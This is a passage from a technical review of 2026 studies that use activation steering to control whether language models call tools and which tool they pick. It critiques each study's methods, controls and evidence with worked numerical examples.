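Training can strengthen or weaken the tendency. Shi and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-4B with its base version, which has not had instruction tuning or other post-training. The base version already had a positive offset and called tools on 65.9% of the When2Call prompts, compared with 59.2% for the finished model. Post-training therefore reduced over-calling somewhat. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, by contrast, the number of tool calls rose by up to 65% during reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers.

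## Steering whether the model calls a tool

Steering can alter how often a model calls tools without changing its weights or prompt. Gong and colleagues steered with a tool-call vector, and Shi and colleagues with an offset correction, mainly to test explanations. Five other studies from 2026 instead develop steering as a way to control tool calls.

Two of the five papers come from the same group. In July, in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) steered models that begin each step of their work with a heading. In August, Chen and colleagues used their first-token score to find a single direction for all tools. In *ASA* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues pick a vector to suit the domain of the request. Ke and colleagues steer only when a detector predicts an error, and Shportko and colleagues strengthen a feature that reinforcement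 learning added to a model.

| Study | Source of the direction | Where it is added | What it takes to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, August | Requests with high and low call scores | Every position, one layer | A few thousand unlabelled requests |
| Chen and colleagues, July | Headings that open reasoning and headings that open a tool step | Heading tokens, one layer | 60 transcripts written by GPT-4o |
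| *ASA* | Requests labelled as needing or not needing a tool | Last prompt token, one layer | 320 labelled requests, plus a router and probes |
| Ke and colleagues | Neuron outputs in correct and failed runs | Last prompt token and first five output tokens, many layers | Eight sampled replies per request, plus two detectors |
| Shportko and colleagues | One crosscoder feature | Wherever the feature is active, one layer | A crosscoder trained on 80,000 texts |

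Any of these vectors could work by changing what the later layers compute or just by directly raising the opening token's score. An added αv largely stays in the hidden state until the output, where it adds α(v · u) to the score of a token with output weights u. Researchers could distinguish these two effects by comparing their vector with one of the same length along u, or by removing their vector's component along u. None of the five studies reports either test, so the evidence is indirect.

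### One direction for all tools

Chen and colleagues gave each model a web search tool, a calculator and a Python tool, with a system prompt that allowed tool use but did not require it. Their questions came in equal parts from PopQA (facts about people, places and works, many of them obscure), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and two puzzle sets about sorting words and working out dates. The method has four steps:

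1. Score each question by the first-token score, s(q).
2. Within each type of question, take the tenth with the highest scores and the tenth with the lowest.
3. At each layer, subtract the average hidden state of the low group from that of the high group, both read at the last prompt token. The result is v.
4. Choose a layer on held-out questions, then add αv to the hidden state at every position.

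Both groups contain the same mix of question types, so v can't simply be the difference between trivia and arithmetic. It may still reflect other differences within a type, such as how obscure or long a question is.

Without steering, the share of questions on which the five models called a tool ranged from 7% (Qwen3-4B) to 83% (a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model). At α = −2, all five stopped calling tools. At α = +2, Qwen3-4B called a tool on 82% of questions, and the other four called one on every question.

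The vector mostly did not change which tool the models chose. At α = +2, Qwen3-4B used search for all of its PopQA calls, the calculator for 99% of its GSM8K calls and Python for 90% of its calls on the puzzles. Gemma and GPT-OSS rarely chose Python at any steering strength and used search or the calculator for most puzzles.

Strong steering also damaged some calls. At α = +3, Qwen3-4B began to write malformed calls in the single-tool setting where it had been most ready to call. At high strengths, Gemma and GPT-OSS sometimes called tools that did not exist, and their 100% call rates include these calls. Once a model starts a call, it has to name a tool, so it may invent one when no listed tool fits.

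Chen and colleagues then tested the general vector on six tools they had not used to compute it: translation, weather, unit conversion, email, SQL and stock prices. For comparison, they computed a separate vector for each tool and scaled it to the same length as the general one. At α = −2, the general vector lowered the log-probability of the tool-call token by 20 to 27, which was more than the tool's own vector did for every tool except SQL. For SQL, the general vector lowered it by 20.2 and the SQL vector by 22.9.

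The test on new tools shows that the vector isn't tied to the original three tools, but not that it acts on the decision to call a tool. Because all calls share an opening token, a vector that only lowered that token's score would also work on unseen tools, and one that only raised it would not change which tool the model chooses. The test also measured only the token's log-probability, and only when the vector was used to suppress calls.

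### Where in the network the push works

In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the effect of steering depended on the layer. Below layer 7, steering changed the token's log-probability by less than 2, even at α = ±4. The effect was strongest and most regular in layers 21 to 24. At layer 22, going from α = −4 to α = +4 changed the log-probability by 37, a factor of about 10¹⁶ in probability. In the last layers, the effect was large but erratic. At layer 27, for example, α = −2 lowered the log-probability by 11.6, but α = −4 lowered it by only 3.9.

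Chen and colleagues infer that the model computes the decision in the middle-to-late layers, and that interventions at later layers act increasingly on the output itself. The band does leave at least a dozen later layers to respond to the change, and it is close to the layer where Gong and colleagues' vector first became fully effective in Qwen3-8B. But the map again shows the score of the opening token, and a vector added at layer 22 can affect the output directly as well as through later layers. The study also has no comparison with random vectors.

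Two further interventions fix the state's position along the direction instead of shifting it. With v̂ as v scaled to length 1, clamping replaces the position with a chosen value c:

h′ = h + (c − h · v̂)v̂

Ablation is the case c = 0. Chen and colleagues expressed the clamp values in standard deviations from the model's normal average and tested them on 150 questions.

| Position along the direction | Qwen3-4B call rate | Gemma-4-E4B call rate |
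|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5% | 37% |
| 2 below average | 1% | 1% |
| Average | 3% | 61% |
| 2 above average | 11% | 100% |
| 3 above average | 16% | 100% |
| Ablation | 11% | 90% |

Ablation raised the call rate because both models' states normally lie on the negative side of zero, so removing the component moves them toward calling. Clamping controlled Gemma's decision almost completely but Qwen3-4B's only weakly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the decision also depends on differences between questions, which clamping erases.

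Another possible reason is that clamping moved the states less than adding 2v did. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the averages of the top and bottom tenths would be about 3.5 standard deviations apart. Adding 2v could then move a state by up to about seven standard deviations along the direction, well past the strongest clamp. Clamping at five or six standard deviations would distinguish the two explanations.

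### Do the new calls land on the right questions?

Chen and colleagues report that the induced calls "land precisely on the questions the model cannot answer". Their main PopQA sample can't support this, because all 200 questions came from the least popular tenth of the dataset, and Qwen3-4B answered only 29% correctly from memory. About 71% of randomly placed calls would therefore land on questions the model gets wrong.

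With live web search, steering raised accuracy from 0.29 to 0.56, at an average of about 1.1 searches per question. Adding a prompt that encourages searching raised accuracy to 0.58. Across the five models, accuracy rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5, so the induced searches were usable and helped. But because the model averaged more than one search per question, the accuracy gain is also weak evidence of whether it picked the right questions to search.

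A separate test sorted PopQA questions by page views of the subject's Wikipedia article and used 40 questions from each tenth. Without steering, Qwen3-4B's call score was nearly the same in all ten groups. With positive steering, the model searched more often for obscure subjects than for well-known ones. This is the best evidence in the study that the vector does more than raise the opening token's score. If it only added a constant to scores that started out about equal, the call rate should have risen about equally in every group, unless the scores within the groups were spread out differently.

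Popularity is only a rough guide to what a model knows. For example, one of the obscure questions asks which country the Valea Seacă River is in, and a model could guess Romania from the name. A direct test would record which questions the model answers correctly without search, then compare the rate of induced calls on those questions with the rate on the others. Chen and colleagues do not report that comparison.

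They also tested whether the direction carries the difference between known and unknown subjects. Gemma normally searched on 95% of obscure questions and 69% of popular ones. After they ablated the direction, it searched on 99% and 97%, and they conclude that the direction carries the signal. But any change that pushes both rates close to 100% will nearly close the gap. Clamping the component along the direction to a value that keeps the overall call rate the same would be a fairer test.

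### Vectors taken at headings

The models in the July study had no tool-call token. Chen and colleagues instructed them to begin every step with "###" and one of five headings: Reasoning, Code, Search, AskUser or Final Response. The heading therefore determines whether the model uses a tool and which one.

The researchers read the hidden state at the "###" token. For each type of tool, they subtracted the average state before tool headings from the average state before Reasoning headings. Adding this vector at new "###" tokens pushes the model toward reasoning and away from the tool. They also tried the reverse, projecting the vector out as in the ablation above.

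They tested five Mistral and Llama models at layers near the middle of the network. The table gives the accuracy and the average number of tool calls per problem on two tasks: math problems, where the tool runs code, and questions about recent facts, where it searches the web.

| Model | Math: normal | Math: added | Math: projected out | Recent facts: normal | Recent facts: added | Recent facts: projected out |
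|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.90, 13.3% | 0.56, 11.8% | 4.82, 11.8% | 1.67, 49% | 1.12, 39% | 2.92, 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.93, 51.0% | 0.35, 48.3% | 2.25, 48.8% | 2.05, 56% | 1.50, 45% | 3.87, 44% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 2.35, 46.0% | 0.52, 43.5% | 2.66, 39.8% | 1.19, 59% | 1.20, 47% | 1.87, 45% |
| Mistral-Small | 1.55, 76.0% | 0.13, 65.4% | 2.21, 71.0% | 1.73, 62% | 1.48, 49% | 3.20, 51% |
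| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.53, 67.5% | 0.82, 63.2% | 4.31, 60.5% | 2.08, 63% | 1.90, 49% | 2.99, 48% |

Adding the vector cut tool calls on math problems by 77% to 92% and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 10.6 points. On questions about recent facts, it removed fewer calls but lowered accuracy by 10 to 14 points. On a third task, where the model should ask the user for missing details, all five models recovered fewer of those details with the vector added. Projecting the vector out increased tool use and lowered accuracy in every case.

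Chen and colleagues interpret the losses as a sign that the models were already fairly well balanced, so a push either way made things worse. With the vector added, Mistral-Nemo searched about as often as before (1.19 and 1.20), yet its accuracy on recent facts fell by 12 points. It may have searched at the wrong moments, but the vector may also have harmed its performance in ways unrelated to how often it calls the tool.

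Two checks on Llama-3.1-8B tested whether the vector only suppresses the word "Code". When the researchers renamed the heading to "Action_B", the vector still removed 70% of calls. With JSON fields instead of headings, it removed 64%. A vector computed from JSON transcripts removed only 15.5% of calls in the heading format, so the effect depends partly on the format.

These checks don't rule out that the vector simply raises the score of the word "Reasoning", which would suppress a tool heading under any name. The vector points toward the state before "Reasoning", and the first check renamed the tool's heading but not "Reasoning". In this format, it is even harder than with a dedicated token to tell whether steering changes the decision or only the score of a word.

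### What the geometry does and does not show

Chen and colleagues found that the angles between the vector and the states before tool headings varied widely and formed two clusters. If the vector marked tool steps consistently, these states would all point against it. The states before Reasoning headings were almost at right angles to the vector, and in Llama-3.1-70B the tool states were too. The researchers suggest that the angles are irregular because a tool exists only in the prompt, unlike a concept such as sentiment, which training has built into the weights.

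Despite these angles, position along the vector separated Llama-3.1-70B's tool headings from its Reasoning headings with an AUROC of 0.945. A trained probe separated them perfectly, but steering along its direction was much less effective. This shows that the best direction for telling two states apart is not always the best for steering. On 200 math problems, steering along the probe's direction left 1.24 calls per problem, compared with 0.24 for the difference of averages and 1.68 for a random vector of the same length.

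Chen and colleagues also argue that different tools have largely distinct internal signatures. The vectors for pairs of tools had cosine similarities of 0.32 to 0.64. The three tools' vectors also shared few of the dimensions in their top tenth by entry size, with a three-way overlap of 0.04 to 0.07, where 1 means identical sets.

Neither figure supports the argument well. Sets chosen at random would have a three-way overlap of only about 0.004, so the observed overlap is at least ten times what chance would produce. But all three vectors contain the same Reasoning average, which alone makes them somewhat similar. If the three tool averages and the Reasoning average were unrelated and equally large, the cosine between two of the vectors would be 0.5, in the middle of the observed range. The July geometry therefore doesn't contradict the single direction that the same group found in August.

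### A feature added by reinforcement learning

Shportko and colleagues looked for a direction by comparing two models instead of two groups of requests. Their crosscoder reserves some features for Qwen2.5-3B as trained by reinforcement learning, some for the base model, and shares the rest. To steer the trained model, they multiply the activation of one of its reserved features:

h′ = h + (α − 1)aw

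where a is the feature's activation and w its direction. With α = 32, this gave the gain of 65 points in "tool correctness" mentioned earlier.

The study's more prominent figure, an average gain of 31.1 ± 9.7 points across 48 crosscoders, is the rise from 19% to 50% that came from passing activations through the crosscoder without steering. Shportko and colleagues suggest that this filters out noise, but the accuracy of the crosscoder's approximation barely correlated with the gain (r = 0.08).

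The measure also reveals little about whether the model makes good decisions, because a reply counts as correct if it names any listed tool. In all 48 cases, the share of replies that named a listed tool was within two percentage points of the share that contained a correctly formatted call. Nearly all the gain therefore came from the trained model writing calls in the right format more often. The strengthened feature responds to the call template, so strengthening it probably affects whether the model starts and correctly formats a call more than how it judges whether a call is useful.

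Strengthening the feature can make the model call a tool when the user has not asked for anything specific. In one example, the prompt listed seven functions for lists and text, and without steering the model replied that the request was unclear and asked what the user wanted. With the feature strengthened, the model wrote a user message itself, asking how to split the numbers 1 to 5 into chunks of two, and then called `split_list` to do it. The scoring counted this as a success. The evaluation had no requests where the model should not call a tool, so it could not measure false calls.

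The 65-point gain is also the best result from many combinations of features and strengths tried on the same 40 prompts, and the researchers did not repeat it on new ones. Strengthening 33 features of an ordinary crosscoder raised the score by 70 points at a steering strength of α = 6 but did not raise it at α = 64.

### Why one fixed push trades one error for another

A constant push affects every request in the same way, which limits the errors it can correct. Suppose the log-odds of a call are 2, 0.5 and −1 for three requests that need a tool, and 1, −0.5 and −2 for three that do not. If the model calls whenever the log-odds are above zero, it misses one necessary call and makes one unnecessary call.

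Adding 1.5 to every request's score fixes the missed call but produces two false calls. Subtracting 1.5 removes the false call, but the model then misses two necessary calls. Changing α has the same effect as moving the decision threshold, because the order of the six requests stays the same. The AUROC therefore stays at 6/9, or about 0.67.

A gate uses a second readout to decide which way to push each request:

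new log-odds = old log-odds + c × g

where g is +1 if the readout predicts that a tool is needed, −1 if it predicts that none is, and 0 if the software should leave the request alone. With c = 1.5 and a gate that is right every time, all six decisions come out correct. But if the gate wrongly pushes the request at 0.5 away from calling, it turns a correct call into a missed one. The result can be only as good as the gate.

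The effect of steering a real model varies somewhat between requests, since later layers may respond to them differently. The popularity pattern in the August study may be an example. The trade-off is still large in practice. Ke and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on 222 requests, of which 177 had no suitable tool and 45 required one.

| Steering | False calls | Required calls made | Requests steered |
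|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 75.6% | 0% |
| Always away from calling | 0.6% | 51.1% | 100% |
| Always toward calling | 57.6% | 91.1% | 100% |
| Gated | 3.4% | 91.1% | about 30% |
| Gated with the true labels | 0.6% | 91.1% | 26% |
| Same number of requests, chosen at random | 24.3% | 71.1% | about 30% |
| Gated, random vector | 5.6% | 80.0% | about 30% |

Gating achieved most of the benefit of both constant pushes. Steering the same number of randomly chosen requests had almost no effect on false calls and made the model miss some required ones, so the improvement comes from choosing the right requests.

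### Steering by domain

*ASA* selects a vector for each request as well as setting the gate. A router first reads the hidden state at one layer and assigns the request to math, code, search or translation. The software then combines a general call vector with one for that domain to form v, and a probe for the domain sets g. It adds gαv once, at the last prompt token.

The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, which opened calls with a written marker, and 192 requests, half of which needed a tool. The reported rates correspond to these counts:

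| Version | Correct calls (of 96) | False calls (of 96) | Calls naming an allowed tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 | 14 | 96% |
| Full method | 34 | 5 | 74% |
| Without the gate | 35 | 48 | 72% |
| General vector only | 38 | 8 | 70% |
| Domain vector only | 12 | 21 | 76% |
| Mismatched domain vector | 41 | 11 | 63% |
| Perfect router | 34 | 1 | 80% |
| Random vector | 10 | 8 | 94% |

Removing the gate left the number of correct calls about the same but made false calls almost ten times as common. The domain vectors seem to matter much less. The general vector alone produced slightly more correct calls than the full method, and a mismatched domain vector produced even more. A perfect router removed most of the remaining false calls, but this could be because it chose a better probe rather than a better vector. The main drawback of steering is that the model got tool names wrong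 much more often.

The method still missed 62 of the 96 necessary calls, although the probe almost perfectly separated requests that needed a tool from those that did not (AUROC 0.9996). The software could instead write the opening marker itself whenever the probe predicts that a tool is needed. *ASA* does not compare steering with this simpler approach, so it is unclear what steering adds to the probe.

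The results also show that a probe can distinguish the two kinds of request from a model's hidden states even if the model never calls a tool. A smaller model with 0.5 billion parameters gave a probe AUROC of 0.9994 but made no tool calls, with or without steering. The probe may have relied on differences in wording between the two kinds of request.

Using a logit lens, Wang and colleagues found that the vector raised the opening marker's logit by 0.84 at α = 1, while a random vector hardly changed it. They take this as evidence that the vector represents the intention to call. But a logit-lens result like this also suggests that the vector points partly along the marker's output weights, so at least some of the effect may come from raising the marker's logit directly.

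### Detecting errors with a few neurons

Ke and colleagues built their gate from individual neurons in the MLP blocks. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the hidden state. One detector predicts false calls and another predicts missed calls. If the first gives a probability above 0.7, the software steers the model away from calling a tool. Otherwise, if the second gives a probability above 0.7, the software steers the model toward calling one. If neither does, the model runs unchanged.

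The smallest detectors needed only 2 to 16 neurons to detect false calls and one or two to detect missed calls. But at the study's main setting, random neurons with the same spread across layers matched the detectors' AUROC to within about 0.01. The information is spread so widely that many small samples of neurons contain it. Steering the neurons with the largest detector weights also had no more effect than steering control neurons.

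The steering vectors come from a much larger set of neurons, the 3% that contribute most in correct or failed runs. For false calls in Qwen3-4B, that is 13,440. About three quarters of the vector's total size is in layers 21 to 27, which overlap with the band Chen and colleagues found in a closely related version of the model.

Averaged over six models, gated steering cut false calls from 13.1% to 2.6% and raised the share of required calls made from 68.9% to 83.1%. The gains varied by model. Gemma-3-4B made 8% of its required calls without steering and still only 51% with it.

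In Qwen3-4B, when the gate chose the requests, a random vector cut false calls from 27.1% to 5.6%, nearly as far as the proper vector did. Much of the suppression in this model may therefore come from disturbing the computation when the model is about to make a false call. In Llama-3.1-8B, a random vector had no effect on false calls, while the proper one cut them from 11.7% to 5.2%. Getting the models to make calls they had missed depended more clearly on the vector's direction, as one would expect, since a disturbance is more likely to break a call than to create one.

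Ke and colleagues also steer during the first five output tokens, so their vectors can affect the start of the call as well as the state that leads to it. Their steering changed how often models called tools but did not change how accurate the arguments were.

The detector takes about 1.6 milliseconds per request, while the prototype's steering code made generation about 22% slower. Lost accuracy can be a bigger drawback than the slowdown. On When2Tool, a vector that Ke and colleagues had computed from their own data reduced calls labelled unnecessary by 18.5 points more than a random vector did, but Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 3.8 points. The test used the same labels for every model, so steering removed some calls that were labelled unnecessary but that Qwen3-4B needed.

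## Reading and switching which tool the model picks

The vectors in the previous section change whether a model calls a tool but mostly don't affect which tool it picks. For example, the tool-call vector that Gong and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B acts on the token that opens every call. Wu and colleagues study which tool the model then picks. Their main prompts already open a JSON call and end with the quotation mark before the tool's name.

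The experiments covered 12 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The main results come from the eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and most of the more detailed tests use Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### One average per tool

For each tool, Wu and colleagues take two or three requests that should lead to a call to it. They record the hidden state at the last prompt token for each request and average the states:

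h̄ₜ = (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n

The result is the tool vector of tool t. It takes one forward pass per request and no training. To read a new request, they compare its hidden state h with every tool vector by cosine similarity and pick the closest:

cos(h, h̄ₜ) = (h · h̄ₜ) / (|h| |h̄ₜ|)

To switch the model from tool a to tool b, they add a multiple of the difference between the two tool vectors, once, at the last prompt token:

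h′ = h + α(h̄_b − h̄_a)

Suppose the weather tool's vector is (3, 1), the search tool's is (1, 3), and a new weather request produces the state (2.8, 1.4). The state's cosine similarity is 0.99 with the weather vector and 0.71 with the search vector, so the readout picks the weather tool. The direction from weather to search is (1, 3) − (3, 1) = (−2, 2). Adding 0.7 times this direction to the state gives (1.4, 2.8), which has a similarity of 0.71 with the weather vector and 0.99 with the search vector, so the readout now picks the search tool.

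Real tool vectors are much harder to tell apart, because every prompt contains the same tool list and template. In Gemma 3 4B, the vectors of 200 tools had an average pairwise similarity of 0.96, so the readout depends on small differences.

The model switches tools only once the strength α passes a threshold. In a small test at the last layer, Gemma 3 4B switched none of 20 pairs at α = 0.5 and 95% of them at α = 0.7. Across the eight models, the switching rate passed 50% at an estimated α of 0.50 to 0.61. This fits the simple picture above, in which a request lying exactly on its own tool's average would be halfway to the other tool at α = 0.5. The similarities change gradually as α grows, but the call changes all at once because the model writes whichever name scores highest.

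### Does the reading reflect a choice or only the request?

Wu and colleagues first scored the readout on requests from BFCL, counting it as right when the closest tool vector belonged to the benchmark's correct tool. They compared the readout with the calls the models wrote, for both instruction-tuned models and their base versions.

| Model | Base: correct calls | Base: correct readouts | Tuned: correct calls | Tuned: correct readouts |
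|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3% | 75% | 92% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5% | 61% | 95% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 82% | 90% | 53% |

Gemma's base models almost never wrote the right call, yet the right tool could be read from their hidden states most of the time. Trouble with the call format doesn't explain this gap, since the 4B base model still got only about 1% of calls right when given the opening of the call. The gap is smaller in other base models. Qwen3-4B's base version wrote 58% of calls correctly, and 80% when given the opening.

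In an earlier ICML workshop abstract, Wu and colleagues took the gap as a sign that pretraining forms a representation of the right tool and that instruction tuning later connects it to the output. A comparison in the latest version of the paper weakens this reading. BGE-small, a small model that turns text into a vector, received only the request, without the tool list or access to the language model. It identified the right tool for 81% of requests, about as often as the best base-model readout. A hidden state that merely reflected what the request was about could therefore produce the same numbers.

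BFCL's candidate tools often differ in subject, which makes it easy for the encoder to pick the right one. MetaTool has a harder test with ten similar tools per request, where subject is less of a clue. The encoder was right for 75% of requests on that test, more than the readout in Gemma 3 4B (72%) and Qwen3-4B (43%) but less than the readout in Llama 3.1 8B (77%).

The comparison depends somewhat on how one reads the states. With a trained linear classifier instead of cosine similarity, the figures were 76%, 57% and 79%, compared with 74% for the encoder. The states of Gemma and Llama may therefore contain slightly more information than the encoder extracts, but Qwen is still far behind.

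A better test keeps the request fixed and changes the tool list. Wu and colleagues gave three models one request for each of 15 tools, once with the full list and once with the requested tool deleted. With the tool deleted, the models named another listed tool in 35 of 45 cases. The researchers then compared the hidden state from each run with the vectors of the 14 remaining tools to see which state predicted the replacement.

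At the last layer, the state from the shortened list predicted it in 22 of the 35 cases, and the state from the full list did so in 7. An encoder given only the request would give the same answer both times, so the hidden state must also reflect which tools are available. Part of this gap is expected because the last-layer state directly produces the next word. A middle layer of each model provides a better test, and there the counts were 16 and 8. This gap is smaller and rests on few cases, but the request alone can't explain it.

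Wu and colleagues also steered between tools that share a topic. τ-bench's airline environment has 14 tools, of which 11 are specific to airlines. Between these, steering produced the full target name in 52% of 25 pairs on Gemma 3 4B and 44% on Qwen3-4B. The rates over a wider sample that included the generic tools were 70% and 60%. (A probe on longer airline conversations could also predict the next tool better than its controls.)

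A difference in what the user wants could still explain these switches, though a difference in broad topic can't. Requests to cancel and to book a flight have the same topic but different wording. If a vector acted on the choice itself, the call would switch, but it would also switch if the vector made the model's state for a booking request resemble its state for a cancellation request. The deleted-tool test is therefore better evidence against the request-only reading than steering within one topic is.

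### How often steering switches the call

The main switching test uses 15 invented tools, including `get_weather`, `search`, `send_email`, `calculate` and `play_music`, which give 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs of source and target. For each pair, the researchers built the vectors from two requests per tool and steered the model on a third request they had left out. A switch counted only if the model wrote the target's full name. The other columns report 30 pairs from each of three lists of real APIs, including ToolBench, a large collection of web services.

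| Model | 15 invented tools | Airline | Retail | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 57% | 10% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73% | 70% | 47% | 30% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78% | 47% | 43% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B | 71% | 77% | 50% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 70% | 77% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78% | 60% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 57% | 47% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 60% | 57% | 27% |

Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1% of the 210 pairs. In the three models that Wu and colleagues examined closely, random vectors of the same length switched at most three pairs at any layer tested, so the steering vector's direction matters.

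The exact rates are less certain than the table suggests. When the researchers left out a different request for each tool, Gemma 3 4B switched 80 or 104 pairs instead of 119. Averaged over the three choices of left-out request, the rates are about 48% for Gemma 3 4B, 64% for Qwen3-4B and 57% for Llama 3.1 8B, somewhat below the main figures. For the real-API columns, the researchers built the vectors partly from the test requests, which should have made switching easier. On newly written requests for the same three lists, steering reached the target in 6 to 19 of 30 pairs, compared with at most one for a random vector.

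Steering still works after several changes to the set-up. Vectors built from paraphrased requests worked as well as the originals, and vectors built from English requests also switched calls for requests in Chinese, Japanese, French and Spanish. When the researchers removed or added five tools, the original vectors still switched 18 to 20 of 20 pairs on the two 4B models, but only 11 on Llama.

Steering also works without knowing which tool the model was about to call. Subtracting the average of all 15 tool vectors from the target tool's vector produced 68% to 80% as many switches as steering with that knowledge. Building the vectors from ambiguous requests, such as "Should I bring a jacket to Oslo?", reduced successful switches more, from 28 to 12 out of 30 on Gemma 3 4B.

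### The limit set by shared names

Steering at the last layer can change only the first token of the tool's name, because the model computes every later token from the unedited prompt and the tokens it has already written. Four of the 15 tools (`get_weather`, `get_news`, `get_stock_price` and `get_directions`) start with the same token, `get`. Steering a weather request toward `get_news` therefore promotes a token the model would have written anyway, and the model still completes the name as `get_weather`.

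Counting the pairs gives the highest possible score:

- Eleven tools have a first token of their own, and a request for any of the other 14 tools can reach them. That makes 11 × 14 = 154 pairs.
- A request for one of those eleven tools can reach at most one `get` tool, because the model always completes `get` the same way for a given request. That adds 11 pairs.
- A request for one `get` tool cannot reach another, so the remaining 12 pairs add nothing.

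The total is 165 of 210, or 79%. The three strongest models reached 161 to 163 (77% to 78%), nearly the maximum for this list. When Wu and colleagues renamed the tools so that each had its own first token, switches rose from 119 to 187 on Gemma 3 4B and from 150 to 188 on Qwen3-4B. With labels such as `tool_00` and `tool_01`, which all begin the same way, at most 2 pairs switched on any of seven models.

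The same limit explains most of the failures on long lists. In a looser test on three models, steering produced the full target name in 63% to 75% of pairs with 15 tools but only 20% to 25% with 150. At least 90% of the misses began with the target's first word and ended as some other name. The decline was uneven, since two of the models had higher rates with 100 tools than with 75, and the third had the same rate. The number of overlapping names in the sample seems to matter more than the length of the list.

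The ToolBench list has three APIs in each of five domains, and APIs in the same domain share a first token (the finance APIs all begin with `finance_`). Steering almost always made the model pick an API from the right domain, but it picked the right API about a third of the time, as expected if the model completed the shared prefix without regard to the target. Steering with a direction built only from domain averages produced exactly the same hits and misses.

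Wu and colleagues conclude that the direction encodes the domain and not the individual API. But at the last layer, any two directions that promote the same first token produce the same name, so the tool vectors might contain information about the individual API that this edit can't use.

Shared first words could also explain why steering fails on near-synonyms, which Wu and colleagues attribute to nearly parallel tool vectors. Steering from `send_email` to `send_message`, which start with the same word, never worked on any of the three models. Steering between `get_weather` and `fetch_weather`, which have even more similar vectors but different first words, worked in two of four trials on every model. Four trials per pair are too few to separate the two causes.

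Similarity does have some effect of its own: steering switched the model's choice less often when the two tools were more alike. Among MetaTool's similar tools, it switched 64% to 68% of 995 calls overall, but 47% to 57% for the most similar third of the pairs and 67% to 84% for the least similar third.

### Why the arguments follow

After a switch, the arguments often fit the new tool. When Wu and colleagues steered "Set alarm for 7am" toward the stock-price tool, Gemma 3 4B filled in the ticker symbol AAPL, which nothing in the request suggests. Because the vector is applied at the last layer, it changes the first token of the tool's name but cannot transmit a plan for using the tool. The model generates the rest from the prompt and the text so far, so once the name is in place, it can look up that tool's fields in the prompt and fill them.

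The test in which Wu and colleagues supplied the target's name without steering supports this. On Gemma 3 4B, the arguments fitted the new tool in 70% of 30 cases both with the name supplied and with steering. On Qwen3-4B, they fitted in 27% of cases with the name supplied and 23% with steering. Llama 3.1 8B did better with the name supplied (53% against 43%), but there was no difference among the cases where steering had switched the name.

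Familiar field names helped a great deal. When the researchers replaced labels such as "ticker" with "p1" and "p2", the share of correct arguments fell to 10% on Gemma, 0% on Qwen and 30% on Llama. They also tried to change an argument from "Tokyo" to "Paris" while keeping the same tool, and failed in all 30 trials. They made that edit at the last prompt token, well before the model writes the city, so the failures are little evidence about whether an edit at a later position could work.

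### Does steering only raise the score of a name?

Like the vectors that induce calls, a steering direction between two tools could work just by raising a token's score. To test for this, Wu and colleagues built an output direction for each pair of tools from the output weights u of the first tokens of their names:

output direction = u_b − u_a

They first adjusted the weights for the network's final rescaling. They then steered each model at eight depths, using four vectors of equal length: the steering direction, the steering direction with its component along the output direction removed, the output direction alone, and a random direction. The table gives the number of switches out of 210 at selected layers (numbered from zero), on the list where every tool name starts with a different token.

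| Model and layer | Steering direction | Without output part | Output direction | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | 108 | 101 | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 23 | 170 | 101 | 203 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 33 (last) | 187 | 1 | 210 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 24 | 123 | 103 | 69 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 28 | 183 | 147 | 175 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 35 (last) | 188 | 2 | 210 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 63 | 60 | 9 | 1 |
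| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | 121 | 110 | 72 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 31 (last) | 165 | 1 | 210 | 1 |

At the last layer, adding the output direction switched the tool choice for every pair. The steering direction stopped working there once its output-aligned part was removed, even though that part is small (the cosine between the two directions is only 0.13 to 0.25). In the middle layers, the steering direction without that part worked better than the output direction.

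In a stricter test, the researchers removed the parts along the output directions of all 15 tools. On the original list, 92% to 100% of the switches remained at the layer where the steering direction had its largest lead, but at most 2 of 210 remained at the last layer. They had picked the best middle layers using the same requests they tested, but the steering direction kept its lead at those layers when they left out different requests.

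These tests changed the paper's main conclusion. According to the ICML workshop abstract, steering worked mainly along one row of the output weights, the row for the first token of the target tool's name. Steering along that row alone switched 93% to 100% of calls, and the rest of the steering vector had almost no effect. This still holds at the last layer, but the later experiments show that at earlier layers, a different part of the vector can switch the call.

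The abstract also reported switching rates of 93% to 100% for models with at least 4 billion parameters. The newer figures are lower mainly because a switch counts only if the model produces the full tool name. When only the first token has to match, the rates on held-out requests are still 81% to 100%.

However, the middle-layer advantage holds only across a narrow range of layers. In Gemma 3 4B, it was clear at layer 20 but gone by layer 23. Steering at the middle layer also switched fewer calls than steering at the last layer. In Gemma, it switched about half of them.

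Output weights may also do badly in middle layers because hidden states there are not yet in the form those weights fit. In Qwen3-4B's base version, applying the output weights to layer 23 identified the right tool for 30% of BFCL requests, about the chance rate, while tool vectors from the same layer identified 59%. The steering direction could therefore work better than the output direction even if both represented only the next word, such as "search".

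One could test whether tool vectors represent more than the tools' names by building them under one set of names and steering in a middle layer under another. If the vector for the search function still made the model call that function by its new name, the vector would represent more than the old name. If steering stopped working or the model produced the old name, the vector would more likely represent only that name.

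### Where the choice appears in the network

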